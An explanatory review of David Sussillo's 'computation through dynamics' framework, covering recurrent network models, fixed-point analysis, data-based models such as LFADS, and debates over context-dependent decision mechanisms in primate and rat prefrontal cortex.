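# Computation through dynamics in David Sussillo's review articles

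## What the two reviews argue

Computation through dynamics (CTD) is the hypothesis that a population of neurons processes information through the way its firing rates change together over time. A neuron's firing rate is how often it produces spikes, the brief electrical pulses neurons use to signal. According to the hypothesis, the population starts in one pattern of activity, the connections between its neurons move it through a series of other patterns, and the final pattern is the result of the computation.

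Two review articles by the computational neuroscientist David Sussillo set out the idea of computation through dynamics and a method for investigating it. He wrote *Neural circuits as computational dynamical systems* (2014) alone. Vyas, Golub, Sussillo and the Stanford neuroscientist Krishna Shenoy wrote the longer *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics* (2020), which gave the framework its name.

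### Where the reviews come from

Sussillo is a research scientist at Meta Reality Labs and an adjunct professor at Stanford, according to his contributor profile in The Transmitter. He earned his doctorate at Columbia University under the theorist Larry Abbott, then did postdoctoral work with Shenoy and worked at Google Brain before moving to Meta.

Sussillo worked with Abbott on recurrent neural networks (RNNs), artificial networks whose units feed back on one another, so that past activity affects the present state. Brains are full of such loops, which makes RNNs a natural model for them. But an RNN can behave chaotically, with tiny differences in its starting state growing until its behavior is unpredictable. In a memoir extract included in *David Sussillo on persistence, luck and the bonds between life and work*, by Sussillo and Rivera Rosario, Sussillo recalls that when he joined Abbott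 in 2006, most neuroscientists thought recurrent networks were the right model of the brain, but nobody believed it was possible to train them. The method he and Abbott devised, FORCE learning, exposes a chaotic network to a strong, consistent pattern until its activity synchronizes with the pattern, while gradually adjusting the network to produce the desired output. They published it in 2009 as *Generating Coherent Patterns of Activity from Chaotic Neural Networks*, which the podcast Brain Inspired lists with the 2014 review as background to its interview with Sussillo. Researchers could now train a network on the same task as an experimental subject, such as judging which of two tones is higher, work out how the network does it, and treat the answer as a hypothesis about the brain.

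Shenoy's contribution came from motor cortex, the region that plans and drives movement. Edward Evarts had recorded single neurons there in awake monkeys in the 1960s, and researchers after him mostly asked what each neuron's firing stands for. They took the question from visual cortex, where a neuron's rate depends on such things as the angle of a visual stimulus. In symbols, neuron *i* fires at the rate

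x_i(t) = r_i(param₁(t), param₂(t), …)

where the parameters are quantities in the body or the world, hand velocity for example, and the function r_i describes how that neuron responds to them.

Researchers have found many such parameters in motor cortex since the 1980s, and *From Parametric Representation to Dynamical System* lists direction, speed, trajectory and posture among them. This approach helped produce brain-machine interfaces, which turn neural activity into commands for a device, but it could not explain the complicated, time-varying firing of many individual neurons. According to *Duration-modulated neural population dynamics in humans during BMI controls*, firing often matched several parameters at once, and the match changed from task to task and even within a single movement. Vyas and colleagues say the field never agreed whether the activity represented high-level quantities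 such as hand velocity or drove the muscles more directly. They instead ask what principles generate the patterns of activity.

### From a pendulum to a population of neurons

A dynamical system is anything whose present condition, together with whatever acts on it from outside, determines how it changes next. Vyas and colleagues write this as

dx/dt = f(x(t), u(t))

Here x is the list of numbers that describes the system's state, dx/dt is the rate at which those numbers change, u is the external input, and f is the rule that determines dx/dt from x and u.

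Their worked example is a frictionless pendulum, whose state is two numbers, position and velocity. Position alone is not enough, because a pendulum at the bottom of its swing may be moving left or right. Velocity is the rate at which position changes, and gravity changes the velocity by an amount that depends on the position, so the two numbers at one moment determine the two numbers a moment later.

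A pendulum's state at any instant is a single point in a state space, with position on one axis and velocity on the other. If the bob is pulled to the left and released, the starting point, far left with zero velocity, is the initial condition. The path the point then follows is the trajectory, in this case a closed loop. A flow field shows f for all starting points at once, with an arrow at every point of the plane to show where the state would move from there. While a finger pushes the pendulum, the state departs from the path the arrows mark out. Afterwards it follows the arrows again from wherever the push has left it.

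The same terms apply to neurons. The spike counts of N neurons in a short window, say 10 milliseconds, give a point in a space with one axis per neuron. This point is the population state. If three neurons fire once, twice and not at all, the point is (1, 2, 0). Successive windows give successive points, which form the trajectory. The initial condition is the pattern of activity at the start. The arrows of the flow field reflect the wiring of the circuit and the internal workings of its cells, and input from the senses or other brain areas takes the place of the finger.

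The neural case is messier than the mechanical one. Researchers usually work with smooth firing rates, which they must infer from spike counts. A recording may also include a hundred neurons or more. Because neurons tend to vary together, ten or twenty dimensions can often capture about 95 percent of the variance, but that is still far too many to draw. Driscoll, Golub and Sussillo (2018), in *Computation through Cortical Dynamics*, compare the usual two- and three-dimensional plots to following a play by the actors' shadows. They also warn that someone who searches for the right projection may find one to fit nearly any hypothesis.

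By itself, the equation rules out very little. Driscoll and colleagues point out that u needs limits, because an unrestricted input could drive the population along any path, and f would then explain nothing. Vyas and colleagues also leave out changes in the synapses between neurons and the activity of unrecorded neurons, though both affect real circuits. The testable claim is therefore narrower than the equation. During a task, the state of the recorded population, together with fairly simple inputs, should largely predict what the population does next.

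### Fixed points and contextual inputs

Most explanations within the framework rely on a few features of the flow field. A fixed point is a state where dx/dt is zero, so the system stays there unless disturbed. A pendulum with friction has one fixed point when it hangs straight down at rest and another when it balances exactly upright. The first is an attractor, because the pendulum settles back after a nudge. The second is a saddle point, which draws states in along some directions and pushes them away along others. Almost any disturbance topples the upright pendulum, but a pendulum swinging up with exactly the right speed stops at the top. A line attractor is a row of fixed points, like the bottom of a level gutter, where a marble rolls down the sides but stays wherever along the length it comes to rest.

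In a neural population, an attractor is the simplest model of memory, because activity that strays from it returns. A line attractor can hold a graded quantity, such as the evidence so far for one choice over another. Each new piece of evidence moves the state a little way along the line, and the state stays there. Trained networks accumulated evidence this way in a study of decisions in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. In a linear system, however, the stored value degrades unless the system is precisely tuned.

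A contextual input is a constant or slowly changing input that alters how the network evolves and responds to other inputs, but supplies no data for the computation. It works because neurons are nonlinear. The same extra drive may greatly change a moderately active neuron's firing rate but barely affect one near its maximum. A steady input that shifts every neuron's operating point can therefore change the population's flow field without altering any connections.

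Experiments can help distinguish an initial condition from a contextual input. Driscoll and colleagues discuss a timing task from Mehrdad Jazayeri's laboratory in which animals perceived two signals, "ready" and "set", and then had to wait before responding. Depending on the context, the correct wait was either the interval between the signals or one and a half times that interval. Jazayeri's group trained two kinds of RNN on the task. One kind received the context as a brief pulse, which could affect only the initial condition, while the other received it as a steady input throughout the trial. The networks with the steady input matched the activity in the animals' frontal cortex more closely, which favors the contextual-input explanation.

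### From a source of hypotheses to a framework

*Neural circuits as computational dynamical systems* (2014) starts from the observation that recordings from cortex reveal complex changes over time, and that how these give rise to behavior "remains a mystery". Sussillo argues that the field needs plausible hypotheses in terms of dynamics, and that researchers can get these from RNNs optimized for tasks like those that experimental subjects perform. His example is the use of RNNs to explain puzzling recordings from prefrontal cortex.

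In the slides for their talk *Computation through dynamics*, Sussillo, Mante and Newsome contrast optimized networks with the traditional procedure, in which a modeler guesses a mechanism, builds it and compares it with data. The guess may be too clever or not clever enough. With an optimized network, the modeler specifies only the task, then finds out what mechanism training has produced. The slides cite precedents from 1988 and 1993.

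Vyas and colleagues keep this use of RNNs, which they call task-based modeling, and add data-based modeling, in which the researcher trains an RNN to reproduce recorded neural activity. In both cases, the network stands in for a circuit that is expensive to record from and hard to study under new conditions. A data-based model should resemble the recordings because it was trained to, so its value lies in what researchers can learn from its equations. If a task-based model resembles recordings that were not used to train it, that is some evidence that the brain uses a similar mechanism, though how much is uncertain. Driscoll and colleagues caution that an RNN gives just one example of how to do a computation, and that choices about its setup can strongly affect which solution it finds.

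The 2020 review also has a much wider scope. It opens with an unusually long mathematical primer, then covers movement, motor learning, timing, decisions and working memory. It gives mixed support to the 2014 review's promise that networks would generate hypotheses. In 2015 Sussillo and others trained RNNs to produce muscle activity, and the networks developed rotating patterns like those that Shenoy's group had reported in monkeys in 2012. Vyas and colleagues remark that someone could have trained the networks first and used them to make a prediction, but nobody did. They also concede that the framework's predictions have been hard to falsify, because a strong test requires experimenters to push the neural population into states of their choosing and measure the consequences.

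### The dispute over "computation"

Since the middle of the twentieth century, the dominant account in cognitive science has held that thinking consists of procedures that act on representations, internal items that stand for things, much as a program acts on data. In the 1990s, the philosopher Tim van Gelder and others used the mathematics of dynamical systems to argue against that account. Their "dynamical hypothesis" held that cognitive agents can be understood as dynamical systems and, more boldly, that they are dynamical systems, and that computation and representation are the wrong terms for what goes on in them. The title of Sussillo's 2014 review, "Neural circuits as computational dynamical systems", would seem nearly contradictory to someone who shared van Gelder's view, because it describes dynamical systems as computational.

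Some neuroscientists share the suspicion. Kelty-Stephen, Cisek and colleagues (2022) reject the metaphor of the brain as a computer, though they credit it with giving the study of mind a material basis. The theoretical neuroscientist Romain Brette goes further in *The brain, in theory*, a summary of his 2026 book. He concludes that computation, code, information and other engineering concepts suit biological cognition poorly, and points out that nobody engineered the brain and that its parts are living cells that develop and organize themselves.

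Brette argues against the "biological computer" on the grounds of programmability. In *'The Brain, In Theory,' an excerpt*, from the book's fourth chapter, he takes a computer to be something that a user can instruct at will, and he considers what could be the brain's user. Evolution does not qualify, because the genome contains no list of synaptic strengths and natural selection has no goal. Learning does not qualify either, because synapses change according to processes of their own, and a cat cannot program itself to play chess. Networks of model neurons can implement any logical function, but only if a modeler sets the connections, and by that standard a heap of loose transistors would also be a computer.

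This last point bears on the 2020 review, in which Vyas and colleagues stress that RNNs can approximate any f. They use that fact to justify RNNs as a modeling tool and draw no conclusion from it about whether brains are programmable. Computation in their sense requires no programmer or stored instructions. Driscoll and colleagues give the clearest definition, in which the population moves from a state that represents a question to a state that represents the answer. The transition carries out the computation, and the input determines what kind of answer emerges. In the timing task, the question is an interval and a context, and the answer is the moment to respond. Brette allows that whether the brain computes is a separate matter from whether it is a computer, so his argument from programmability does not rule out this usage.

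The bold dynamical hypothesis is harder to satisfy, because the definition still uses the word "represents". CTD rejects the idea that each neuron's firing stands for a parameter, but it keeps the idea of representation. Colins Rodriguez, Perich and colleagues (2024), in *Motor Cortex Latent Dynamics Encode Spatial and Temporal Arm Movement Parameters Independently*, show how close the dynamical and representational views can be. In three monkeys reaching for randomly placed targets, each direction of movement corresponded to a fixed trajectory of the population state, and the trajectories encoded the timing of the movement independently. Eliasmith, in *Computational neuroscience*, likewise combines neural coding, computation and dynamical systems theory. Ashwin (2024) makes only the mild claim that the mathematics of dynamical systems is often a useful way to view systems that perform computational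 tasks.

The definition may also be too broad. Driscoll and colleagues begin with a pebble falling into a pond. An observer can work out from the ripples when and where it landed, so almost any physical system can serve for memory or computation. But this depends on an observer to interpret the ripples, and a critic may say that "question" and "answer" are likewise labels that an experimenter attaches to a brain. The best reply is that other brain areas and the muscles respond to the population state, and what the animal does depends on the signals that reach them. That gives "answer" a meaning inside the animal, although the experimenter still chose the task.

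Brette's other arguments concern the equation more than the word. In a trained RNN the connection strengths stay fixed while the activity changes, but in a brain, he observes, both change, and only the modeler separates them. Vyas and colleagues accept this separation when they set synaptic change aside, which is reasonable for a trial that lasts a few seconds but much less so for learning. Brette also holds that firing rates are not states of the brain, because they are rates of events. A pendulum has a position at every instant, whereas a neuron's spikes can be counted only over a period of time. In CTD the firing rate is an abstraction, which is justified only to the extent that the rates at one moment predict the rates at the next.

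## Training a network and finding its fixed points

To study a computation in this framework, a researcher first chooses between a task-based and a data-based model. Training either one yields a set of equations that works, but the researcher must then find out how it works.

### Setting up the two kinds of model

The standard method for doing so comes from Sussillo and Barak, in *Opening the Black Box*, which appeared in 2013. Each of the N units in their networks has an activation x_i, which changes according to

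dx_i/dt = −x_i + Σ_k J_ik r_k + Σ_k B_ik u_k, with r_i = tanh(x_i)

The term −x_i makes the activation decay toward zero when nothing drives the unit. The matrix J holds the strengths of the connections between units, and B carries the external inputs u into the network. The "firing rate" r_i is a smooth function of the activation that levels off at −1 and 1. It can be negative, so it corresponds only loosely to a real neuron's rate. The output is a linear readout, which means a weighted sum of the rates:

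z(t) = Σ_i w_i r_i(t)

The connection weights start out random. A training loss measures how far the network's output z(t) is from the correct output z_target(t). The loss is usually the mean squared error, the average of |z(t) − z_target(t)|² over time and trials. An optimization algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss.

For a data-based model, the loss compares the network with recordings instead. One widely used example is LFADS (latent factor analysis via dynamical systems), which Chethan Pandarinath and others published in 2018. It estimates the firing rates behind the spikes of a single trial. An encoder infers an initial condition from the spikes, and an RNN called the generator runs forward from there to produce a rate for every neuron. *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* (Versteeg, McCart and colleagues, 2026) describes a further module, the controller,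 which infers the generator's external inputs during the trial. The loss falls when the estimated rates make the recorded spikes more probable, and rises when the inferred inputs stray from the modeler's prior assumptions, such as that inputs are rare.

### The search for fixed points

Once the network is trained, its equation has the form dx/dt = F(x) as long as the input stays constant. The fixed points are the states where F(x) = 0. Running the network forward until it settles will find attractors, and running it backward will find points that repel in every direction. Neither will find saddle points. Sussillo and Barak therefore define

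q(x) = ½|F(x)|²

which is half the squared speed of the state. This quantity is never negative, and it equals zero at every fixed point of any kind. A computer can therefore search for fixed points by changing x to make q smaller, ignoring the direction in which the network itself would move.

The search has to start from many states, because q can have many separate low points. Sussillo and Barak run the trained network on its task, pick states at random from the trajectories, and minimize q from each of them. This concentrates the search on the part of the state space that the network uses.

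The next step is linearization. If x* is a fixed point and δx is a small displacement from it, then

d(δx)/dt ≈ A δx, where A_ij = ∂F_i/∂x_j at x*

The matrix A is the Jacobian, the table of partial derivatives of F. For the network above, A_ij is J_ij times the slope of tanh at x_j, minus 1 when i = j. Along the eigenvector of a real eigenvalue λ, a small displacement changes in proportion to e^(λt), so it shrinks if λ is negative and grows if λ is positive. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and indicate rotation. Their real part gives the rate of growth or decay, and their imaginary part gives the speed of rotation. A fixed point is an attractor if all the real parts are negative and a saddle if some are negative and others positive.

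Sussillo and Barak illustrate the method with a system of two variables:

x1' = (1 − x1²)x2

x2' = x1/2 − x2

The second equation is zero when x2 = x1/2. Given that, the first is zero only when x1 is 0, 1 or −1, so the fixed points are (0, 0), (1, ½) and (−1, −½). The Jacobian has the rows

(−2x1x2, 1 − x1²) and (½, −1)

At the origin these become (0, 1) and (½, −1). The eigenvalues solve λ² + λ − ½ = 0, which gives about 0.37 and −1.37, so the origin is a saddle. Displacements grow along the direction (1, 0.37). A state just to one side of the saddle ends up at (1, ½), and a state just to the other side at (−1, −½). Both eigenvalues are −1 at each of those points, so the points are attractors. The starting state determines which attractor the system reaches, and the saddle lies on the boundary between the two sets of starting states.

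### A network that stores three bits

The same analysis works on networks far too large to draw. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units on a memory task with three inputs and three outputs. Each input occasionally sends a pulse of +1 or −1. Each output must hold the sign of the latest pulse from its matching input and ignore the other two inputs, so the network needs eight distinct memories.

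They ran the network through every possible transition between memories, took 600 states from the trajectories, and minimized q starting from each. The searches converged on 26 distinct fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each memory. Another 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction, and trajectories that started just off these saddles went to the memories on either side. The last two had four unstable directions each and no obvious function.

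Sussillo and Barak tested whether a saddle between two memories plays a role in how the network switches between them. They took the transition that flips the first bit from −1 to +1 while the other two stay at −1, and increased the size of the input pulse from 0 to 1 in small steps. As the pulse grew, the trajectory passed closer to the saddle, until the state crossed over and settled in the new memory. The saddle therefore acts as the threshold for that transition. The experiment is easy in a model because the researcher controls every input exactly.

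Nobody designed this layout. Some pairs of memories have more than one saddle between them, which does not happen in classic hand-built memory networks.

### Slow points

Many tasks do not need a perfect memory. If a network has to hold a value for 30 seconds, a state that takes 1,000 seconds to drift noticeably is good enough. Such a state is a slow point, where q is small but not zero.

Sussillo and Barak found slow points in a network of 100 units trained to compute a moving average. Pulses with random values between −1 and 1 arrived 5 to 30 seconds apart, and after each one the network had to output the average of the last two, which required it to store two graded numbers. The trained network had a sheet of slow points with only two fixed points on it. An engineer might instead build a plane attractor, a flat sheet of fixed points with one direction for each number. At every slow point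 on the network's sheet, two eigenvalues were close to zero, which let the state rest almost anywhere on the sheet. Activity in all other directions decayed quickly, returning the state to the sheet.

They then replaced the network with a set of linear systems, one for each of 2,000 slow points, and at every time step used the system for the nearest point. After a new pulse, the linear systems had to store the new value and move the previous value into the older one's place. The mean squared error was 0.0067 for storing the new value and 0.074 for moving the previous one. These correspond to typical errors of about 0.08 and 0.27, which are substantial for pulses between −1 and 1. The original network's error on its task was around 10⁻⁷. The linear systems thus capture how the network works but perform the task much less precisely.

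Slow points can matter even where no fixed point exists. Sussillo and Barak give a two-variable system in which a small change to one parameter makes two fixed points merge and vanish. A local minimum of q remains where they met, and trajectories still funnel through that region, slowing down as they pass. A search that accepted only exact fixed points would miss this slow point.

### Where the method fails

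Linearization is accurate only near the point where it is done. Vyas and colleagues illustrate this with the Duffing oscillator, a nonlinear system with three fixed points: two centers of oscillation and a saddle. Linear systems describe the motion well near each fixed point, but not the larger movements farther out.

How far from a fixed point the linear approximation holds depends on the network. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 200 units to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies, with a constant input specifying the frequency. The trajectories ran far from any fixed point, yet the imaginary parts of the unstable eigenvalues closely matched the required frequencies. For all 51 frequencies, the linear term in the expansion of F was at least twice as large as the quadratic term.

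The sine-wave network also shows why inputs complicate the search. Each input value gives a different F with its own fixed points, and the fixed points that explained the oscillations did not exist without the input, so Sussillo and Barak had to include the right constant input in each search. If the input changes continuously, there is no single F to analyze, and they left that case for later work.

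The search may also miss fixed points. Starting from states the network visits makes it likely to find the relevant ones, but no number of starting states guarantees a complete list. Once the researcher has a list, it may be unclear which point to use for a given state. Researchers conventionally choose the nearest, which may not give the best approximation.

Linearizing around fixed points also has a theoretical limitation. The Hartman–Grobman theorem guarantees that a nonlinear system behaves qualitatively like its linearization near a fixed point, but only when no eigenvalue has a real part of zero. Line attractors, one of the framework's main models of memory, have such an eigenvalue, so the theorem does not cover them. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), who cite the theorem in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, say that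 this has not caused major trouble in practice.

To address the practical problems, they train a switching linear model alongside the RNN to explain it. This model moves between linear systems as its state changes. A small auxiliary network takes the current state and outputs the point to linearize around. The loss includes one penalty when that point is not a fixed point of the RNN and another when the linear model's state differs from the RNN's. After training, the auxiliary network provides a point for every state, so no separate search is needed.

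Smith and colleagues tested the switching model on a three-bit memory task and on a task in which the context determines which of two inputs to add up. With the standard method, they had to restart the linear prediction from the RNN's true state at every step, because the errors otherwise built up and the trajectories diverged. The switching model could run through whole trials without these restarts and still had a much smaller error.

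However, in the memory task the joint training changed the network's fixed points, even when the researchers started from a network that had already learned the task. The method can therefore produce a network that is easier to explain than the one they wanted to understand. The change was slight in the context task and when they put the switching model inside LFADS. They fitted that version to 2,296 reaching trials with recordings from 202 neurons in a monkey, and it described the movements with a single linear system for all 108 types of reach.

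### Judging data-based models

A further problem with data-based models is that the network may reproduce the recordings by a different mechanism from the brain's. For years the main test of a model was how well it predicted activity it had not been trained on. The survey *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics* (2026) credits the 2021 Neural Latents Benchmark with standardizing this test, for which researchers had each chosen their own data to hold back.

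A model can predict well and still have the wrong dynamics, so researchers need to test it on a system whose equations they already know. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* (Versteeg, McCart and colleagues, 2025) supplied simulated recordings from networks trained on three tasks. A developer fits a data-based model to the simulated spikes and then compares it with the network that produced them. The version published in October 2026, which replaced "Benchmark" with "Toolkit" in the name, has five tasks. Sussillo is a coauthor of both versions.

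Versteeg and colleagues identify three ways a model can fail. It may miss real features of the activity (underfitting), include features that the original network lacks, or attribute activity to external input when the network's own dynamics produced it.

The researchers trained 35 models of different sizes on the three-bit memory data. The smallest underfitted and the largest produced spurious features. In a simulated hippocampal memory task, larger LFADS models fitted the firing rates better, with R² (the share of variance explained) rising from 0.68 to 0.77. But the share of the models' internal activity that the true activity could account for fell from 0.97 to 0.92, so selecting the model with the best fit would have given a less accurate account of the mechanism.

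Misattribution is the most serious failure for fixed-point analysis. Versteeg and colleagues fitted LFADS to the three-bit memory data without giving it the inputs. Some of the models had internal activity almost identical to the original network's but none of its relevant fixed points, because their controllers supplied as input what the generator should have produced. Only the models that accurately inferred the inputs recovered the right fixed points, and researchers usually cannot check the inferred inputs when they work with real recordings.

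The toolkit does offer substitutes for the other two checks when the truth is unknown. One measures how well a model predicts neurons withheld from its input. The other measures whether a model's internal activity can be reconstructed from the firing rates it predicts, which is often impossible if the model contains features that the real system lacks, because those features often don't affect the rates. Both measures agreed closely with the true scores across the 35 models. A Princeton thesis, *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark extended to Neural ODE Models of Perceptual Decision-Making* (2025), tested the toolkit's earlier version on a decision task, with less encouraging results. The measures of internal activity were reliable only for low-dimensional models, and some models fitted the data without preserving the original network's timescales.

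A related difficulty is that many different sets of connections can produce the same activity. *JEDI* (Jamkhandi, Korojy and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a model that generates a separate set of connections for each trial or context and restricts each set to a few dominant patterns. When fitted to simulated activity from a network with known fixed points, the model explained 94 percent of the variance and recovered a similar ring of fixed points.

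In another test, Jamkhandi and colleagues drove a simulated network with inputs that oscillated at 1 to 10 cycles per second, and the eigenvalues of the inferred connections changed with the frequency. The oscillation came from outside the network, but JEDI's equation has no term for external input, so the inferred connections had to account for it. This is the reverse of the LFADS error. They count the result as a success, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know what the circuit does by itself.

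### From sentiment classifiers to transformers

The fixed-point method also works on networks unrelated to neuroscience. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, with Sussillo as senior author, applied it in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) to RNNs that read a review word by word and judge whether it is positive or negative. They trained four types of RNN on three collections of text.

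The activity of individual units looked unintelligible, but two or three dimensions captured about 90 percent of the variance. Minimizing q gave about 500 approximate fixed points for each type of network that lay along a curve and formed an approximate line attractor. Words such as "great" pushed the state toward one end and words such as "horrible" toward the other, while neutral words barely moved it. The state's position along the line at the end of the review determined how the network classified the review.

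These networks update once per word, and each update multiplies a displacement by its eigenvalue λ, so the displacement fades over roughly |1/ln|λ|| words. In the network that Maheswaranathan and colleagues describe in most detail, displacements faded over about 1,000 words in the slowest direction and about 100 in the next two. The average review in that collection had about 175 words, so the line could retain evidence from the first sentence to the last.

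For a single word, the linear approximation was off by about 10 percent. The errors accumulated over whole reviews, and the linearized network classified much less accurately than the original. The explanation is also incomplete, because a network that only adds up positive and negative words cannot handle "not bad". On Yelp reviews, the more elaborate RNNs scored around 95 to 96 percent, against 93.4 percent for a simple model that ignores word order, which suggests that the RNNs used some information about order. But on IMDB film reviews, the simple model beat all four types of RNN, so the line attractor may explain nearly all of what the RNNs do there. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo addressed context in a separate 2020 paper.

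Most language models are now transformers, and the method does not apply to them directly. An RNN compresses the text so far into a state of fixed size and applies the same rule F at every word. A transformer stores separate activity for each earlier word in its context and combines information from all of it through an operation called attention. This store grows with the text, so there is no fixed-size state that could stay the same from one word to the next. Treating the transformer's layers as time steps does not solve the problem, because each layer normally has its own weights and F would change at every step. To look for fixed points in a transformer, a researcher must first decide what to count as its state.

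## Judging whether the mechanism found is the only one

A trained network can perform a task, and its activity can even resemble recordings from an animal, without the network working the way the animal's brain does. The best-studied case comes from *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013), which investigated how the brain ignores information irrelevant to a decision.

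### The color-or-motion task

Two macaque monkeys, A and F, watched a display of randomly moving red and green dots. They moved their eyes to one of two targets to report the main direction of motion on some trials and the more common color on others. A cue at the center of the screen showed which feature to judge. The strengths of the motion and color signals varied independently, so the motion could favor one target while the color favored the other. In about 163,000 trials with monkey A and 124,000 with monkey F, the relevant feature affected the animals' choices strongly and the irrelevant one only weakly.

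Mante and colleagues recorded in and around the frontal eye field, a part of prefrontal cortex that helps select and control eye movements. They analyzed 388 single neurons and 1,014 multi-unit signals, which mix the spikes of several neighboring neurons. They recorded most of these in separate sessions, so the trajectories show average activity, not what the population did on any one trial. They used regression to find four directions in state space, one each for the animal's choice, the motion, the color and the context.

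The recordings did not fit early selection, a common explanation at the time, in which the brain filters out irrelevant information before it reaches prefrontal cortex. Motion pushed the population state along the motion axis whether or not the monkey needed it. Strong irrelevant motion displaced the state further than moderate relevant motion did, yet it had almost no effect on choices, while the moderate relevant motion had a large effect. Each axis also pointed in nearly the same direction in both contexts, so Mante and colleagues also rejected two explanations in which context rotates either the input axis or the choice axis to line the two up only when the input is relevant.

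The evidence on color was weaker because, in monkey F, color produced activity that closely resembled the activity associated with a choice, so the researchers could neither accept nor reject early selection. Their case therefore rests on motion in two animals and color in one.

### How context selects an input

Mante and colleagues then trained an RNN on a similar task. It received noisy motion and color inputs and a contextual input indicating which of the two to judge, and had to output +1 or −1 at the end of the trial. The trained network reproduced the main features of the recordings, but its motion and color signals lasted as long as the inputs did, while those in the monkeys faded earlier.

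A search for fixed points showed that in each context the network accumulated evidence along a line attractor, with an attractor at each end, one for each choice. A brief pulse of motion or color pushed the state off the line, and the state then relaxed back to it. The context determined where on the line it returned.

A system of two variables shows how this can happen. Let x be the position along the line and y the distance from it:

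x' = a·y

y' = −y

Every state with y = 0 is a fixed point, so the x-axis is a line attractor. If a pulse of motion adds (1, 2) to the state, x moves by 1 immediately. It then moves by a further 2a as y decays from 2 to 0, for a total of 1 + 2a. The state ends 1 further along the line if a = 0, but returns to where it began if a = −0.5, because x drifts back by 1. The same input is kept in one context and discarded in the other, although its immediate effect on x is identical.

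The total movement is the dot product of the pulse with the vector (1, a), which Mante and colleagues call the selection vector. A pulse at right angles to that vector has no lasting effect. If a pulse of color adds (1, −2), then a = 0.5 moves the state by 2 for motion and 0 for color, while a = −0.5 does the reverse. In the trained network, the contextual input changes the selection vector by changing the linearized dynamics, and no single connection corresponds to a.

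This way of selecting inputs does not require a good line attractor. Mante and colleagues trained another network using only strong, noise-free evidence, so it did not need to accumulate evidence for long. It developed a saddle point between the two choices instead of a line attractor, but selected its inputs in the same way.

### Other mechanisms that fit the recordings

Eleven years later, Mante and Sussillo were among the authors of a study that greatly widened the range of possible mechanisms. Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, considered every network that accumulates evidence on a line attractor pointing in the same direction in both contexts. If s is the selection vector and i is the displacement that a pulse causes, the pulse moves the state along the line by s·i. To perform the task, a network needs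 s·i to be larger when the input is relevant. The difference between the contexts is

Δ(s·i) = Δs·ī + s̄·Δi

where Δ means the difference between contexts and a bar means the average over them. The first term is selection-vector modulation, the mechanism from 2013, in which context changes the circuit's recurrent dynamics. The other term is input modulation, in which context changes the input itself. Input modulation is direct if the change is parallel to the line attractor, and indirect if it is at right angles to it. Any network of this kind that performs the task must use one of these mechanisms or a mixture.

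The two-variable system can implement all of them. In every row of this table, the pulse moves the state by 1 when it is relevant and by 0 when it is irrelevant.

| Mechanism | Relevant context | Irrelevant context | When the difference in x appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-vector modulation | a = 0, pulse (1, 2) | a = −0.5, pulse (1, 2) | Gradually |
| Indirect input modulation | a = −0.5, pulse (1, 0) | a = −0.5, pulse (1, 2) | Gradually |
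| Direct input modulation | a = 0, pulse (1, 2) | a = 0, pulse (0, 2) | Immediately |

Pagan and colleagues point out that the 2013 analysis could not have detected input modulation in its network because it linearized the equations for the units' activations. In those equations, fixed weights add the input in the same way in every context. But a unit's firing rate is a nonlinear function of its activation, so the same input can change the rate by different amounts in different contexts. Linearizing the equations for the firing rates reveals these differences.

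When Pagan and colleagues trained 1,000 networks and analyzed them in this way, most still relied mainly on selection-vector modulation, as the 2013 network had appeared to. They then used their equation to build networks with any mixture of mechanisms they chose. These networks also performed the task, and their average trajectories looked much like the recordings. The 2013 network's resemblance to the recordings was therefore weak evidence that the monkeys' brains used the same mechanism.

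Models fitted to neural recordings leave the same ambiguity. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* (2024), Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani fitted linear models to responses recorded in monkeys' prefrontal cortex. A model in which context changed the recurrent dynamics fitted the responses as well as one in which context slightly changed the inputs.

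Langdon and Engel's latent circuit model suggests a more specific alternative. It explains a large network's activity with a small circuit whose nodes stand for the contexts, the sensory inputs and the choices. *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* (Tolmachev and Engel, 2025) describes the solution the model finds for the color-or-motion task. The node for the current context inhibits the nodes that carry the irrelevant feature, so only the relevant feature drives the choice.

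The latent circuit conflicts with Mante and colleagues' account of how the circuit handles irrelevant input. In their network, the irrelevant input stays about as strong as the relevant one, and the relaxation toward the line cancels its effect. In the latent circuit, inhibition weakens the irrelevant input before it can influence the choice. In both accounts, irrelevant input can reach prefrontal cortex, so finding it there does not show which is right. Distinguishing them requires measuring how much weaker an input becomes when it is irrelevant. The monkeys' motion signals did become somewhat weaker, but Mante and colleagues judged the reduction too small to explain the behavior.

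That judgment is less secure than it seemed in 2013, because even a small change in the input can matter if it aligns with the selection vector. It may also be hard to measure an input's strength along one fixed axis. In *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multi-dimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020) found that prefrontal cortex encodes relevant and irrelevant information in several dimensions, and that its activity changes during a trial from steady accumulation to rotation.

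### Differences between individual animals

To tell the mechanisms apart, Pagan and colleagues designed a task for rats. The rats heard 1.3 seconds of randomly timed sound pulses, each from the left or right and high or low in frequency. Depending on the context, they had to report which side or which frequency had more pulses. Because the researchers knew when each pulse occurred, they could estimate how it moved the population state afterward. With direct input modulation, the state's position along the choice axis should differ between contexts immediately after a pulse. With the other two mechanisms, the difference should build up gradually.

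They recorded 3,495 neurons in the frontal cortex of seven rats. How quickly the difference appeared varied widely from rat to rat, even though all performed well. It also varied within individual rats, and a rat's speed for location did not predict its speed for frequency.

These neural differences should affect behavior. If the effect of context takes time to build up, a pulse just before the decision will influence the choice almost equally whether it is relevant or irrelevant, while an early pulse will have much more influence when it is relevant. If the effect is immediate, the timing of the pulse should not matter. Pagan and colleagues measured the neural effect using pulses from the first half of each trial and the behavioral effect using pulses from the second half. The two measures were negatively correlated, as the theory predicts (r = −0.73), but across only 14 points, two for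 each rat. The correlation was about as strong for location or frequency alone, but the evidence was weaker with only seven points each (P < 0.1).

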